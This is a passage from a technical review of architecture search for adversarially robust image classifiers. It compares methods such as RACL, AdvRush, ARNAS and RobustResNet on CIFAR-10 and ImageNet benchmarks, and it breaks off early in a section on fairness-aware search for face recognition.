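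When one function follows another, their constants multiply, and in a blend of operations the constants add up in proportion to the shares. Dong and colleagues use these rules to estimate the constant of the whole network:

$$\Lambda\;\le\;C\prod_{\text{cells}}\;\prod_{\text{nodes }j}\;\sum_{i<j}\beta_{ij}\sum_{o}\alpha_{ij,o}\,\Lambda_o$$

In this formula, $\beta_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from node $i$ to node $j$, $\alpha_{ij,o}$ is the share of operation $o$ on that connection, and $C$ covers the classifier and the loss. The constant $\Lambda_o$ is 0 for an operation that deletes the connection and 1 for a skip connection. For a convolution, $\Lambda_o$ is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any input.

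Suppose an edge is a mix of 50% convolution, 30% skip connection and 20% deletion, with constants of 3, 1 and 0. The edge's constant is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.8. Swapping the convolution and skip connection shares lowers it to 1.4. Small changes in the cell have a large effect on the bound because the factors multiply. If eight cells in a row each contribute one such factor, the product falls from about 110 to 15.

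Dong and colleagues don't adjust the shares directly. They draw them from log-normal distributions, so that the logarithm of the bound is roughly normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The search adjusts these distributions and aims to keep the bound below a target $\Lambda^*$ with probability $\eta$. The full objective is

$$\min_{\mu,\sigma}\max_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}+\theta c+\frac{\rho}{2}c^2,\qquad c=\mu+\Phi^{-1}(\eta)\,\sigma^2-\ln\Lambda^*$$

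where $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, $\theta$ is a multiplier that grows while the bound is too high, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact condition would contain $\sigma$, and the paper uses $\sigma^2$ to make the problem easier to solve. This changes the meaning of $\eta$: with a standard deviation of 0.5, a nominal probability of 90% is really about 74%.

The formula for $\Lambda$ isn't a strict bound either. If a cell has two nodes that each copy the input through a skip connection, its output concatenates the two copies and so changes by √2 times as much as the input, but the formula gives a constant of 1. The penalty also favours deleted edges and skip connections over any convolution whose constant exceeds 1, so only the loss on clean images keeps such convolutions in the design.

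RACL runs no attack during the search, but its results depend heavily on the strength of the penalty. After adversarial training, the network found with the best penalty strength had 53.3% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. PGD accuracy was 45.5% with a tenth of that strength and 51.2% with ten times that strength. The stronger penalty also reduced clean accuracy from 83.9% to 78.7%.

*DSRNA* (2020) offers two measures of robustness, one based on the Jacobian norm and one on a certified bound, which holds for every attack within ε. To compute the certified bound, the method encloses each building block between simple linear functions and combines these across the network. For example, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged never outputs more than $0.75(z+1)$ when its input $z$ lies between −1 and 3. Such linear functions can give a guaranteed minimum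 for the correct class's lead over the others. If that minimum is above zero, no attack within ε can succeed.

The guarantee applies only to the weights it was computed for, and DARTS discards those weights after the search, so the guarantee does not carry over to the final network. The enclosing lines are also somewhat loose at each layer, which may lead the search to prefer designs that are easier to certify over more robust ones.

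*AdvRush* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2021) instead penalises the curvature of the loss around the input. According to *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024), AdvRush is based on the finding that a smooth loss around the input indicates a robust architecture, however the network is trained. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already penalised this curvature while training the weights of a fixed network, and AdvRush applies the idea to the choice of architecture.

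For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian has over nine million entries. Curvature in a single direction $z$ is much cheaper to measure, because it takes only the gradients at two nearby points:

$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)}{h}$$

With a small step $h$, this takes one more gradient calculation than ordinary training, compared with seven for a seven-step attack. However, the measure covers only the area near the image, so it may miss strong curvature further away.

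### Do these measures rank designs correctly?

Jung and colleagues tested Jacobian and Hessian measures on all 6,466 distinct designs in NAS-Bench-201. They averaged the Jacobian's Frobenius norm and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue over ten batches of 256 images, before and after training, and compared the resulting rankings with rankings by robust accuracy. Both measures agreed well with accuracy under FGSM, and under other attacks at small ε. At larger ε they no longer agreed well, especially for AutoPGD.

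One possible reason is that the approximations behind both measures hold only for small changes. Another is that the ranking of normally trained networks under strong attacks at 8/255 is mostly noise, which also weakened clean accuracy as a predictor. The good agreement under FGSM fits both explanations, because FGSM itself relies on the linear approximation and leaves the networks with more accuracy to compare.

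The test also covered only normally trained networks, while most designers of these methods train the final network adversarially. In that setting, a sensitivity penalty is useful only if it predicts better than clean accuracy after standard training, particularly among the best designs. Clean accuracy was already an excellent predictor in Wu and colleagues' data.

### Following a direction that lowers both losses

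RACL's results show how much can depend on the weight of a penalty. Ou and colleagues therefore designed ARNAS, which keeps the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked images as two separate objectives:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\big(\mathcal{L}^{std}_{val}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha),\;\lambda\,\mathcal{L}^{adv}_{val}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w}\mathcal{L}^{adv}_{train}(w,\alpha)$$

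The supernet's weights train on attacked images, and each update of the architecture looks for a direction that lowers both validation losses. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the two objectives, ARNAS uses the shortest vector that lies between them:

$$d=\gamma g_1+(1-\gamma)g_2,\qquad \gamma=\frac{(g_2-g_1)^{\top}g_2}{\|g_1-g_2\|^2}$$

It sets $\gamma$ to 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range.

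Suppose there are only two architecture numbers, the clean loss has the gradient (3, 1) and the attacked loss has the gradient (−1, 1), with $\lambda=1$. The first number pulls the losses in opposite directions, but raising the second increases both. The formula gives $\gamma=4/16=0.25$, so $d=0.25\,(3,1)+0.75\,(-1,1)=(0,1)$. ARNAS leaves the first number alone and lowers the second. Here is what a step of size 0.1 does, compared with ordinary gradient descent on a weighted sum:

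| Method | Direction | Change in clean loss | Change in attacked loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean loss + attacked loss | (2, 2) | −0.8 | 0 |
| Clean loss + half the attacked loss | (2.5, 1.5) | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| ARNAS | (0, 1) | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The weighted sums lower the total loss faster, but at least one of them reduces robustness. ARNAS takes a smaller step that lowers both losses. When the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, $d$ is zero and the search stops, because no small step can lower both. The search may then have reached the Pareto front, but at a point the user didn't choose.

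The weight $\lambda$ still matters, but a small value makes robustness more important, the opposite of its effect in a weighted sum. Whenever $\gamma$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, a step along $d$ lowers both objectives equally fast. Ou and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, which makes the second objective a tenth of the attacked loss, so the attacked loss itself must fall ten times as fast as the clean loss.

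Both losses are also guaranteed to fall only with plain gradient steps. Ou and colleagues update the architecture with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step separately and carries over momentum from earlier steps, so the actual update can deviate from $d$. During the search, they attack with seven steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. ARNAS therefore takes more compute than a search with a simple penalty, but it optimises for robustness against a stronger attack than FGSM.

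The new rule raised clean accuracy from 85.0% to 85.9% compared with a fixed weight in the same search space, and Ou and colleagues report that robustness improved too. They give one result for each rule, so some of the gain may be due to chance. Most of ARNAS's gain in robustness came from the search space. Ou and colleagues allowed the cells near the output to differ from the earlier ones, which raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 51.8% to 52.4%. They also stopped doubling the number of channels at the last reduction in image size, which raised that accuracy to 55.9%. They chose these channel widths by hand, after comparing a few options.

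### Evolving a population of designs

Evolutionary searches can keep many designs at once, each with a different trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Gambella and colleagues note in their survey that many multi-objective searches use NSGA-II, an algorithm that sorts a population of designs into layers. The first layer is the Pareto front, the second is the front of what remains, and so on. The algorithm keeps the best layers and, within a layer, prefers designs whose scores differ most from their neighbours'. It returns a range of designs, so the user can decide after the search how much accuracy to give up for robustness.

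*Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures* (Liu, Cheng and Jin, 2022) describes an earlier method, TAM-NAS, that looks for trade-offs between clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and network size. It also describes E2RNAS, a gradient-based method whose search combined accuracy, robustness and resource limits and took less than one GPU day. The networks E2RNAS found kept only 6% to 11% accuracy under PGD attacks, so including robustness in the objective does not guarantee a robust network.

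NERO-Net, the 2026 method by Valentim and colleagues, evolves designs for clean and attacked accuracy but combines the two into one score:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,C\,A}{C+\beta^2A}$$

Here $C$ is clean accuracy and $A$ is the share of correctly classified images that the network still gets right under FGSM at ε = 8/255. The score is a weighted harmonic mean of $C$ and $A$, and $\beta=4$ gives $C$ 16 times the weight of $A$. The best design found during the search scored 79.8%, with $C$ = 87.5% and $A$ = 33.3%.

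Despite these weights, robustness strongly affects the score when robustness is low. One extra point of $A$ is worth $C^2/(16A^2)$ points of clean accuracy. With $C$ at 87%, that is nearly five points when $A$ is 10%, but less than half a point when $A$ is 33%. The score therefore strongly rewards removing extreme fragility and rewards further gains in robustness less.

Valentim and colleagues left adversarial training out of the search so that any robustness would come from the architecture. They argue that without it, a stronger attack at 8/255 would reduce almost every candidate's accuracy under attack to zero, leaving evolution with nothing to select on. A smaller perturbation limit, such as the 1/255 in Jung and colleagues' searches, might avoid this.

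NERO-Net starts its search from a network found by NSGA-Net and scores candidates only on clean accuracy until the population averages 80%. Early trials showed that a network can look very robust by giving nearly every image the same label, because $A$ counts only images that the network first classifies correctly. NERO-Net therefore penalises any candidate that gives one label to more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images. Requiring a minimum clean accuracy, as Gambella and colleagues do in their general formula for hardware-aware search, would also prevent this.

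Each run evaluates 400 candidates and trains each for at most 30 minutes, for a total of at most 200 hours. Valentim and colleagues observed that small changes to a design affected its accuracy under attack less predictably than its clean accuracy, which makes the search harder to guide. The search improved resistance to FGSM, the attack used in its score, but not to PGD, a stronger attack. After longer standard training, the best design had 47.9% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.1% under 20 steps of PGD.

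### Replacing the attack with noise

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Neural Architecture Search*, tested how much a search loses when random noise replaces the attack. Their first version adds a penalty for the largest change in output that an attacker can cause:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\mathcal{L}_{val}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)+\lambda\max_{x'\in\mathcal{S}(x)}D\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}(x)$ contains every altered version of the image within the limit, and $D$ measures how much two outputs differ. The search also applies this penalty when training the supernet's weights. The first version uses ten steps of PGD to find the worst $x'$. The second draws $x'$ at random from the same range, so it needs no attack.

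Searching with noise instead of attacks reduced the search time from 4.3 GPU days to 0.5. After adversarial training, the network found with noise had 47.5% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 52.7% for the network found with attacks. With standard training, both had about 53.7% accuracy under FGSM, so that test alone would not have shown the difference.

Random noise is much milder than an attack, which follows from Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that small changes add up. If a score depends on $n$ pixel values, each with a slope of size $m$, an attacker who can change each value by up to $\varepsilon$ can move the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With noise drawn evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n/3}$. The attack's effect is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{3n}$, which is 96 for the 3,072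 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

The response to noise still gives some information about the network, because for small changes the average squared shift in the scores is $\varepsilon^2\|J\|_F^2/3$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. Penalising this response is therefore roughly the same as penalising the Jacobian, and probably has the same weakness at larger $\varepsilon$.

### Reusing attacks and predicting scores

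Another way to save compute is to generate the adversarial examples once and reuse them for every candidate. Liu and colleagues describe a search that scored each candidate by adding its accuracy on clean images to its accuracy on 2,812 ready-made adversarial examples. Valentim and colleagues consider such tests an insufficient substitute for attacking each candidate directly. A candidate can score well just because it differs from the network used to generate the examples.

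A search can also discard weak candidates early. When Guo and colleagues allowed every cell in a network to be different, they had too many designs to fine-tune many of them. They instead measured how the relation between each cell's input and output changed under attack. For each pair of an input channel $a$ and an output channel $b$, they averaged the product of the two over all image positions, which gives a matrix $G$ for the cell. They then compared clean images $x$ with attacked images $x'$:

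$$\text{distance}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\|G(x)-G(x')\|^2$$

Among 50 sampled networks, those with a larger distance in the later cells tended to have a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy. Guo and colleagues rejected designs with a large distance and fine-tuned the rest. This saves training, but it still requires an attack on each candidate. The gap is also an imperfect target, because a network that does badly on both clean and attacked images has a small gap.

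Surrogate models predict a design's score from a description of its architecture. In the search by Liu and colleagues, a design consists of 56 choices among four operations. An adversarially trained supernet scores each design roughly on part of the validation images. For some designs, the search also computes a more precise score on all the validation images. It uses these precise scores to train a surrogate that predicts them for new designs.

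NSGA-II then treats the rough score and the predicted score as two objectives. The second objective is meant to guide the search and keep the population varied, so the resulting front isn't simply a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The surrogate can't correct the supernet's errors, because even the precise scores it is trained on come from shared weights.

Most of these methods optimize robustness at a single perturbation limit, ε, although the ranking of networks can change with ε. Wsr-NAS searches for networks that are robust across a wide range of limits. Adding up the losses at several limits would be the direct approach, but five limits with seven PGD steps each would require 35 gradient calculations per batch for the attacks alone. Wsr-NAS reduces this computation by using a small network to estimate the adversarial images at additional limits and a second estimator to predict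 the validation loss. The quality of the search depends on how closely these estimates match the results of real attacks, especially for networks unlike those the estimators were trained on.

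## Do architectures searched for robustness keep their lead in controlled comparisons?

Architectures searched for robustness keep only part of their lead when compared with networks of the same size that are trained and attacked in the same way. After adversarial training, most still beat older hand-designed networks on CIFAR-10, but often by only a point or two, and some fall behind. In the most careful comparison, a ResNet reshaped by a few hand-derived rules beat every searched network.

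### The headline results

These are the main CIFAR-10 results for four methods. Every network was adversarially trained with seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255, and the attacks used the same ε.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Attack | Robust accuracy | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-free | 5.5 million | 82.79% | PGD, 100 steps | 52.57% | DenseNet-121, 47.46% |
| AdvRush | 4.2 million | 85.59% | AutoAttack | 49.28% | DenseNet-121, 47.46% |
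| ARNAS | 4.5 million | 85.92% | AutoAttack | 52.66% | DenseNet-121, 47.46% |
| NERO-Net | 26.7 million | 84.08% | AutoAttack | 33.96% | NSGA-Net, about 40% |

Guo and colleagues tested RobNet in 2019, before AutoAttack existed, so their figures are for PGD. The AdvRush figures come from Ou and colleagues, who tested AdvRush alongside ARNAS. DenseNet-121 has the same accuracy, 47.46%, under PGD in Guo and colleagues' paper and under AutoAttack in Ou and colleagues' paper, which may be a coincidence.

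NERO-Net is the only one of the four that loses its comparison. Valentim and colleagues report 40.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, but they count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Over all test images, its accuracy is 33.96%, about six points below that of NSGA-Net, which was the starting point for the search and has an eighth as many parameters. Valentim and colleagues suggest that NERO-Net, as the larger network, needs more training or a different training recipe.

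NERO-Net does better when the attacker has to limit the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. Under a shortened AutoAttack, it still correctly classified 70.98% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack, compared with 60.79% for NSGA-Net.

### Searching for robustness or for accuracy

Ou and colleagues trained and attacked their networks in the same way, and they included two networks from searches for accuracy alone. This allows a direct check on whether a robustness objective helps:

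| Network | Search objective | Operations per image | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | accuracy | 547 million | 46.79% |
| P-DARTS | accuracy | 551 million | 48.52% |
| DSRNA | robustness | 336 million | 44.87% |
| RobNet-free | robustness | 800 million | 48.56% |
| RACL | robustness | 569 million | 48.59% |
| AdvRush | robustness | 669 million | 49.28% |
| NADAR | robustness | 700 million | 50.44% |
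| ARNAS | robustness | 1,270 million | 52.66% |

RobNet-free and RACL match P-DARTS, AdvRush leads it by 0.8 points, and DSRNA does worse than it. Only ARNAS and NADAR, which adds searched parts to an already accurate network, have a clear lead. For most of these methods, searching for robustness therefore gained little or nothing over a good search for accuracy.

ARNAS has about as many parameters as the other architectures but needs 2.3 times as many operations as P-DARTS, because its early layers are wide and its late ones relatively narrow. The same filter has no more weights in an early layer than in a late one, but it takes more operations there because it slides over a larger grid. Ou and colleagues accept that the number of operations probably affects robustness, so part of ARNAS's lead may come from extra computation.

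The hand-designed baselines may also be weak. The paper lists 38 million operations for ResNet-18 and 60 million for DenseNet-121. Counts this low are consistent with the ImageNet versions, which shrink an image fourfold in each direction before their main layers. This suits large photographs but discards a lot of detail from a 32×32 image. If Ou and colleagues also measured accuracy on those versions, a standard CIFAR-10 version would have been a stronger baseline.

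The same tests show that a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. ABanditNAS, a search that gradually drops operations that seem unlikely to help robustness, produced a network with 81.31% accuracy under FGSM. Its accuracy was 45.73% under 100 steps of PGD, close to ResNet-18's, but only 16.03% under AutoAttack.

When training stops can also decide such comparisons. Late in adversarial training, a network often keeps improving on its training images while its robust accuracy on new images falls. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested each network at the end of training and at its best point. Under AutoAttack, DenseNet-121 had a robust accuracy of 47.16% at the end and 50.34% at its best, and DARTS had 45.16% and 49.98%. These gaps of three to five points are larger than AdvRush's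 lead over either network, so a comparison is only fair if the same rule chooses the point at which each network is saved.

### Equal computation and equal training

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, ran the best controlled comparison. They enlarged AdvRush and RACL until these needed about as much computation as the wide ResNet WRN-28-10. They trained all the networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that combines the loss on clean images with a penalty on how much an attack changes the output. Each figure is an average over three seeds:

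| Network | Design | Parameters | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large-v2 | search | 33.3 million | 47.48% | 23.69% |
| RACL | search | 32.5 million | 51.37% | 25.65% |
| WRN-28-10 | hand | 36.5 million | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| AdvRush | search | 32.6 million | 52.90% | 25.27% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | hand-derived rules | 19.2 million | 54.42% | 26.75% |

AdvRush beats the ordinary wide ResNet by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and matches it on CIFAR-100. RACL performs about as well as the wide ResNet, and RobNet performs clearly worse. RobustResNet-A1, the team's own design, beats all of them with little more than half the parameters.

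RobNet-large-v2 was 3.4 points more accurate than WRN-28-10 under 20-step PGD in Guo and colleagues' tests, but here it is 3.1 points less accurate under an attack with the same number of steps. The training recipe is the likely reason, because changing it raised WRN-28-10's accuracy under this attack by 8.8 points and RobNet's by only 2.3.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the searched networks. AdvRush and RACL come from searches for small networks, and a cell that works well at four million parameters may not be the best choice at 33 million. The RobNet in the table also isn't the strongest of its family, since RobNet-free was 2.3 points more robust in the original tests with a sixth of the parameters. ARNAS appeared later and isn't in the comparison. The results therefore show that a lead among small networks may not hold when the networks are enlarged, but they don't establish which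 design is best at the original size.

### Rules for robust ResNets

A ResNet consists of several stages, each working on a smaller grid than the one before. A stage's depth is the number of blocks in it. Huang and colleagues (2021) tried five depths for each stage of a three-stage wide ResNet and adversarially trained all 125 combinations. The standard design, with five blocks in each stage, ranked 45th. The best design had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last, and used half as many parameters as the standard design. All of the top five had a shallow last stage.

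Narrowing the last stage worked about equally well and saved more parameters. The paper's rule is to use relative widths of 10, 10 and 4. Applying it to a wide ResNet produced WRN-34-R. Across four training methods, WRN-34-R was 0.6 to 1.6 points more accurate under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 than a standard design of nearly the same size.

The two networks have similar numbers of parameters, but WRN-34-R needs about twice the computation, according to the figures in Huang and colleagues (2022). A standard wide ResNet that needs nearly as much computation as WRN-34-R had 52.63% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.23% for WRN-34-R. The rule therefore adds about 0.6 points at nearly equal computation, although the standard network also needs almost twice as many parameters.

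The rule also helped DARTS, a network found by search. It cut the parameters from 6.6 million to 2.5 million and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.23% to 55.01% at the best point in training. The AutoAttack figures for this network are identical to those for the modified DenseNet, which looks like a copying error. Ou and colleagues made a similar change by hand when they chose not to widen the last stage of ARNAS, and most of ARNAS's gain came from that choice. The other searched networks in their comparison might have improved with the same change.

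The 2022 study went further, training 343 combinations of depths and 512 combinations of widths. It recommends depths in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1 and widths in the ratio 2 : 2.5 : 1, with the total depth and total width in the ratio 7 : 3. A stage's width here is how many times wider it is than in a basic ResNet. If $D$ is the total depth and $W$ the total width of the three stages, the last condition is

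$$\frac{D}{D+W}=0.7$$

If the last stage has depth $d$ and width $w$, the first two ratios give $D=5d$ and $W=5.5w$, so $d$ is about 2.6 times $w$. The user then scales up depth and width until the network reaches the computing budget. For RobustResNet-A1, this gives depths of 14, 14 and 7 and widths of 5, 7 and 3. RobustResNet-A1 is therefore much deeper and narrower than the standard WRN-28-10, which has four blocks in each stage and a width of 10. The team's redesigned blocks also contributed about three points on their largest networks.

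In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern on ImageNet. They trained more than 150 variants of ResNet-50, keeping each at about 26 million parameters. Changing the depths of the network's four stages from 3, 4, 6 and 3 to 5, 8, 13 and 1 raised accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 from 30.43% to 33.33%. Larger filters helped more, raising it to 34.67%. Three changes to the widths each helped alone, but combining all three did worse than any one of them.

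With full adversarial training, the smallest RobArch network beat ResNet-50 by 9.18 points under AutoAttack. Some other networks' figures in the comparison come from a public leaderboard. If the ResNet-50 figure does too, differences in training could explain part of the gap.

All three studies favour a small last stage, and the two later ones also favour deep, narrow networks. Their results differ on finer details. Squeeze-and-excitation, a component that rescales each channel, raised PGD accuracy by 2.2 points in Peng and colleagues' tests but lowered it by 0.6 points in the 2022 study. Ou and colleagues credit ARNAS's robustness partly to its last cells' use of dilated convolutions, whose filters have gaps between their values. Peng and colleagues found that dilation lowered robust accuracy by at least two points, though in a different network and on ImageNet. The effects of these components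 seem to depend on the dataset, the training and the rest of the design.

These rules are also "hand-derived" only in a relative sense, because they come from training hundreds of networks and keeping what worked. The main difference is that RobNet and AdvRush searched for a better cell and used conventional depths and widths, while the hand-derived rules concentrate on depth and width. An automated search over depth and width might find equally good networks.

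### Scores on NAS-RobBench-201

NAS-RobBench-201, with its adversarially trained copy of every design in a small search space, allows a different test. Methods choose from the same designs, and the table gives each choice's accuracy after identical training. Wu and colleagues report these CIFAR-10 results:

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvRush | 58.7% | 33.0% |
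| NASI, training-free | 66.6% | 37.9% |
| EigenNAS, training-free | 76.6% | 47.1% |
| NASWOT, training-free | 76.6% | 47.1% |
| KNAS, training-free | 76.7% | 47.2% |
| Random search for PGD accuracy | 77.1% | 47.1% |
| Most robust design | 79.4% | 48.2% |

AdvRush, the only method here built for robustness, scores 14 points lower than random search. It beats ordinary DARTS, which scores 21.3%, so its curvature penalty may help. But AdvRush extends DARTS, which is known to fail in this search space. AdvRush works much better in the larger space it was designed for, so its success depends heavily on the search space.

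Random search also has an advantage in this test because it can look up the robust accuracy of 150 adversarially trained designs. Without the benchmark's table, training them would take around 275 GPU hours, at an average of about 1.8 GPU hours per run. The four training-free methods need almost none of this computation because they estimate from an untrained network how well it would learn. Three of them still match random search. EigenNAS and NASWOT have identical scores under every attack, which suggests they chose the same design.

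Local search reached 48.1% whether it scored candidates with FGSM or PGD. In this space, a good search with a fast attack like FGSM is therefore enough to come within a tenth of a point of the best design. Searching for clean accuracy falls only slightly further short of it, as Wu and colleagues' earlier results showed.

### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Most robust searches run on CIFAR-10 because adversarial training on larger datasets takes so much computation. Researchers then train the cells they find on other data. Devaguptapu and colleagues had found that searched networks lost ground on harder datasets, though without adversarial training. Ou and colleagues say their results overturn this view, but their evidence is mixed:

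| Dataset | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 55.57% | 26.03% | 21.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | P-DARTS | 58.41% | 30.35% | 25.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | ARNAS | 58.18% | 32.60% | 29.54% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Wide ResNet | 52.10% | 27.82% | 24.83% |
| Tiny ImageNet | P-DARTS | 45.94% | 24.36% | 22.74% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ARNAS | 54.18% | 50.00% | 21.49% |

ARNAS does well on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, it leads only in clean accuracy and under FGSM, and it is the weakest of the three under PGD. Its accuracy falls by more than 28 points between FGSM and PGD, compared with three points for the wide ResNet. A gap this large after adversarial training suggests that ARNAS, like ABanditNAS, resists the single-step FGSM attack in particular. Ou and colleagues didn't test ARNAS on the full ImageNet.

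Guo and colleagues did test RobNet there, with better results. They used a faster form of adversarial training and attacked with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 60.20% | 31.81% |
| ResNet-152 | 58.2 million | 64.44% | 35.99% |
| RobNet-large | 12.8 million | 61.26% | 37.14% |

On ImageNet, RobNet-large is more robust than a ResNet more than four times its size, so a pattern found on CIFAR-10 can carry over. However, RobNet's advantage on CIFAR-10 disappeared under a different training recipe, and no comparable retest is available for ImageNet. The ImageNet test also did not include AutoAttack. Going from 10 to 100 steps of PGD lowered RobNet's accuracy by only 0.02 points, while the ResNets lost about one point. RobNet may be harder to attack, or PGD may have stalled on it. An attack that doesn't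 use gradients would help to tell which.

### Architecture compared with data, training and size

Better training and more data have raised robust accuracy more than better architecture has. Huang and colleagues (2022) compared RobustResNet-A1 with WRN-28-10 at three levels of training, taking the WRN-28-10 figures in the last two rows from other teams' papers:

| Training | WRN-28-10 | RobustResNet-A1 | Gain from architecture |
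|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 100 epochs | 51.66% | 54.42% | 2.8 points |
| Longer training, stronger data augmentation | 57.50% | 59.39% | 1.9 points |
| Longer training, 500,000 extra images | 62.80% | 63.70% | 0.9 points |

Better training and extra images together raise WRN-28-10's accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.1 points without any change to its architecture. The new architecture adds at most 2.8 points, and less as training improves. WRN-34-R's gain also shrinks, from 1.6 points under TRADES to 0.6 points with 500,000 extra training images. Part of the decline in the table may come from differences between the teams' recipes, but WRN-34-R and its baseline were trained the same way at each step.

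A larger network can also improve robustness. With the longer training and no extra images, going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 raised accuracy from 57.50% to 60.07%, using seven times as many parameters. RobustResNet-A2 reached 60.00% with 39 million parameters, compared with 267 million for WRN-70-16. A better architecture can therefore make up for having far fewer parameters, but not for having less training data.

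On 20 December 2022, RobustResNet-A1 was seventh for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Each of the six entries above it used a wide ResNet with at least 250 million more parameters. In January 2023, Peng and colleagues reported that their largest RobArch network had taken first place for ImageNet on the same leaderboard. These rankings are nearly four years old, so they are weak evidence of the best results in late 2026. The leaderboard's "extra data" column counted only external images, so an entry listed without extra data could still have trained on synthetic images from a generative model.

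Defenders of robust architecture search can reply that a developer can improve both architecture and training, and the evidence supports this. Guo and colleagues added a denoising component to ResNet-18 and RobNet-large, and each gained about 0.7 points under PGD, so RobNet kept its lead. In both Huang studies, the proposed designs still helped when the training data included 500,000 extra images, although the gain was smaller.

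A second reply is that architecture matters most for small networks, which have to run on phones and similar devices. Huang and colleagues (2021) provide some support. Their narrowed ResNet with 4.3 million parameters had 54.07% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 53.09% for a standard wide ResNet with 66.5 million. Shrinking the narrowed network to 1.1 million parameters lowered accuracy to 50.90%, while enlarging it to 68 million raised accuracy by only 1.3 points.

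This shows that a good small network can match a poorly proportioned large one, but it doesn't show that architecture helps small networks more. In the 2022 study, RobustResNets of four sizes, from smallest to largest, beat standard wide ResNets with similar computation by 2.8, 3.5, 3.2 and 3.5 points under AutoAttack. The smallest RobustResNet still has 19 million parameters, about four times as many as ARNAS, so the comparison doesn't cover the sizes where the argument matters most.

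## Can architecture search produce a fairer face recognition system?

Architecture search has produced face identification networks with lower error and lower rank disparity than most standard networks, though the improvement is small on one of two datasets. The architecture may not be the cause, because the search also chose the training settings. On VGGFace2, the network it found still makes mistakes about 2.4 times as often on women as on men, which is close to the ratio for standard networks.

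### A search space built around one network

After auditing 355 training runs, Dooley and colleagues built a search around the Dual Path Network (DPN), which had the lowest error on both CelebA and VGGFace2. DPN carries features forward along two paths. One adds each block's output to its input, as ResNet does, and the other appends new features to the existing ones, as DenseNet does.

DPN repeats a block of three convolutions, with filter sizes 1×1, 3×3 and 1×1. Dooley and colleagues replaced each convolution with a slot that can hold any of nine operations. Each operation is a 1×1, 3×3 or 5×5 convolution, with batch normalisation before it, after it or not at all. Batch normalisation rescales feature values to a common range, which steadies training. Three slots with nine choices each give 9³ = 729 designs. Each design has a three-digit name that identifies its operations.

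The search also chose three training settings:

- the head (ArcFace, CosFace or MagFace);
- the optimiser (SGD, Adam or AdamW);
- the learning rate, from 0.09 to 0.8 for SGD and from 0.0001 to 0.01 for the other two.

All 729 designs are close variants of DPN, which was already accurate, so the search can find a fairer version of DPN but can't show how fair a very different architecture might be.

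### How the search compares two objectives

Dooley and colleagues used SMAC3, a Bayesian optimisation program. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts how untried combinations of design and settings would score, and trains promising ones next.

To save compute, a procedure called Hyperband stops weak candidates early. For example, it might train eight candidates for 25 epochs, then continue the best four to 50 epochs and the best two to 100. If training resumes where it stopped, this takes 400 epochs instead of 800. Hyperband also trains some candidates for 50 or 100 epochs before first scoring them, which gives designs that train slowly a better chance. Early scoring could still favour designs that train fast, as Pang and colleagues argued for accuracy searches, but 25 epochs out of 100 is a much longer trial than the single training step in DARTS.

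Ranking candidates requires a single score, and this search has two objectives, error and a measure of fairness, which is rank disparity in the main experiments. ParEGO, the method that Dooley and colleagues used to combine them, computes

$$s=\max_i\,(w_i f_i)+0.05\sum_i w_i f_i$$

Here $f_1$ is the error and $f_2$ the rank disparity, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights that sum to one. Lower scores are better. Suppose that design A has values of 0.2 and 0.6, and design B has 0.4 and 0.3:

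| Weights (error, disparity) | Score of A | Score of B | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.32 | 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.2175 | B |
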